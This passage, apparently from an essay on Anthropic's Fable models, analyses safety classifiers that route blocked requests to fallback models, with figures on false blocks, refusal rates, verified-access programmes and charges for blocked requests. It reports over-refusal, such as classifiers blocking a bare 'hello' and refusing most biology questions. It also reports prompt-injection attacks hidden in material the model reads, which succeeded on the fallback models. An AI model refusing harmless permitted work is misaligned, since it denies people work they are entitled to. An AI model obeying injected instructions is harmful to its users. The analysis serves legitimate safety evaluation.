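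If Anthropic's tests are right, L was very small for this behaviour, because an attacker could get the same help from another model. The formula would then give little reason to annoy programmers by blocking it. But the formula covers only one request at a time. Anthropic also had to satisfy a government that had just made the whole product unavailable, which hurt users much more than some extra fallbacks would.

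### What users and evaluators found

Some early blocks had no plausible connection with weapons. Understanding AI triggered a fallback with a question about protein the day after launch, but got a normal answer when it asked again soon afterwards. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports a complaint from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, that Fable was switching models in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Other users reported that this could happen on their first message.

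Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes one likely cause, which is that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including stored memories, search results and files. A researcher who types only "hello" could trigger a block if the project folder contains work on infectious diseases.

Independent evaluators had trouble working out which model they were testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8 percent of the tasks in its general index. The operators of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable refused about 35 percent of its tasks. Vals AI found that nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions led to refusals.

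These figures are compatible with a fallback in under 5 percent of sessions, because the average depends on who uses the model. If one session in 50 concerned biology and all of those fell back, biologists would find the model unusable, but the overall rate would rise by only two percentage points.

Vals AI's results also give a rough measure of how much a partner can help. It scored Fable once with Opus answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure:

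| Test | With fallback | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, overall | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On the science questions, the fallback recovered nearly 38 percentage points, so b was small for such questions when Opus took over and large when an application accepted the refusal. The overall index hardly changed because it gave little weight to the fields where blocks were common.

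Opus is a less adequate substitute on long, difficult tasks. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) compares two September models with identical weights, Fable 5.1 and the less restricted Mythos 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks such as simulating physics and speeding up graphics-processor code, Fable scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 60.9. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards intervened, although none of the benchmark's listed subjects was cybersecurity. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

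### Narrowing the safeguards

Anthropic improved the biology classifier first. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the early August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. Fable now usually answers questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology without a fallback.

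An 85 percent cut in fallbacks doesn't show how many harmful requests now get through. A developer could achieve the same cut by raising the threshold on the old classifier. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, which supports its claim that the classifier is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Without miss rates from before and after the change, outsiders can't tell how much of the cut came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

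Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that Claude Code users would see around 60 percent fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this reduction came from a policy change that lets users ask Fable to find software vulnerabilities, which was most of what the Amazon researchers had got the model to do in June. Anthropic still redirects requests to write exploits, test a system by attacking it, or search compiled programs for flaws.

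The fallback also introduced a security risk. paddo quotes results from Fable 5.1's system card, in which automated attackers tried to take over the model by hiding instructions in the material it read. Against the stronger attacker, the safeguards passed 64 percent of requests to another model, and all the successful attacks occurred there. None succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself. The classifiers hand over the most suspicious requests and leave Fable with easier ones, which may partly explain this difference. But Anthropic also found that Fable with its fallbacks measured slightly less aligned than Mythos alone, because the fallback models answer some requests that Mythos would refuse. In the formula, K is therefore above zero, and engineers have less reason to block than they would if the partner were harmless.

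The newest version, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9 and keeps strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On its help page, Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates on cybersecurity work and advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development. Biology requests now fall back to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. If users turn off automatic switching, the classifiers still run, and the conversation pauses after a block.

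The harm a missed failure could cause has probably increased. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a biological-risk exercise in which 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model did not reach the next level of biological risk.

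### Better classifiers and verified access

A better classifier is the best way to avoid blocking plainly harmless requests, because it can reduce false blocks without letting more attacks through. But it can't do much when people with different intentions send identical requests. Scientists developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A request for help with such work may contain nothing that distinguishes a medical researcher from someone building a weapon.

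*Verified access* adds information about who is asking. Suppose a person with harmful aims is 50 times as likely as anyone else to ask a certain virology question. If one user in 10,000 has such aims, the probability of harm is about 0.5 percent. If vetting reduces the share to one in a million, the probability falls to 0.005 percent. With a threshold of 0.1 percent, the enforcer should block the question from the general public but allow it from a vetted laboratory.

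In 2025, Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers after manually checking whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with Anthropic's policies and how well they protected information. It now runs two programmes. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos with safeguards designed for research, and keeps the safeguards in other fields in place to limit the damage from a stolen account. The Cyber Verification Program originally offered reduced safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models, but now also accepts applications for Mythos.

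Vetting takes time and excludes people whose work is legitimate but hard to document. In September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Vetting can also fail against the adversaries who matter most. Tom's Guide describes a researcher in an unsupported region who connected through US servers, and other requests that came through a platform serving many life scientists. A vetted organisation still needs monitoring, especially if it passes on other people's requests.

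A narrower tool can help some professionals without giving them the unrestricted model. Claude Security, for example, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs. As paddo observes, the customer receives the model's findings but can't write its prompts. This arrangement works well for a common defensive task, but not for research where nobody can specify the next step in advance.

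### Appeals and charges for blocked requests

Fable's users can edit a blocked request and try again, or report a wrong block, and Anthropic uses the reports to narrow its classifiers. A full appeal would also have a person review the block, with the power to reverse it. At 5,095 blocks per million requests, spending ten minutes on each review would take about 850 hours per million requests. If only one blocked user in 20 appealed, that would fall to about 42 hours, but most false blocks would stand. Reviewers would also need evidence about the user, because the misclassified text may be just as ambiguous to a person.

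User reports are also biased. Some harmless users complain about false blocks, others leave without complaining, and attackers who get through don't report it. A developer who adjusted the threshold using complaints alone would keep loosening it. Anthropic responded at launch by keeping Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to identify false blocks. This put off some users, including the ARC Prize Foundation, which declined to run its private reasoning tests on those terms.

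In biology and the other categories where its false positives are rarest, Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks before any output, which makes repeated attacks more expensive. If a classifier in any category stops an answer partway through, the user pays for the input and the text produced so far, and an answer from the fallback model costs extra.

Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so a blocked request of 20,000 tokens costs 16 cents. An attacker who made 200,000 such requests would pay $32,000, which would discourage a hobbyist but not a government.

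The share of charges that falls on harmless requests depends on the base rate of bad ones. With the monitor from the start of this section and 100 bad requests in a million, 98 percent of the charges would fall on harmless requests. If the false-block rate were a hundred times lower, about a third still would. Anthropic is therefore right to restrict the charges, but it counts a block as a false positive only when the content is outside the scope it meant to block. That scope includes virology, so a vaccine researcher can be charged for a blocked request that Anthropic doesn't count as a mistake. The charge is easier to defend when such researchers can get verified access quickly.
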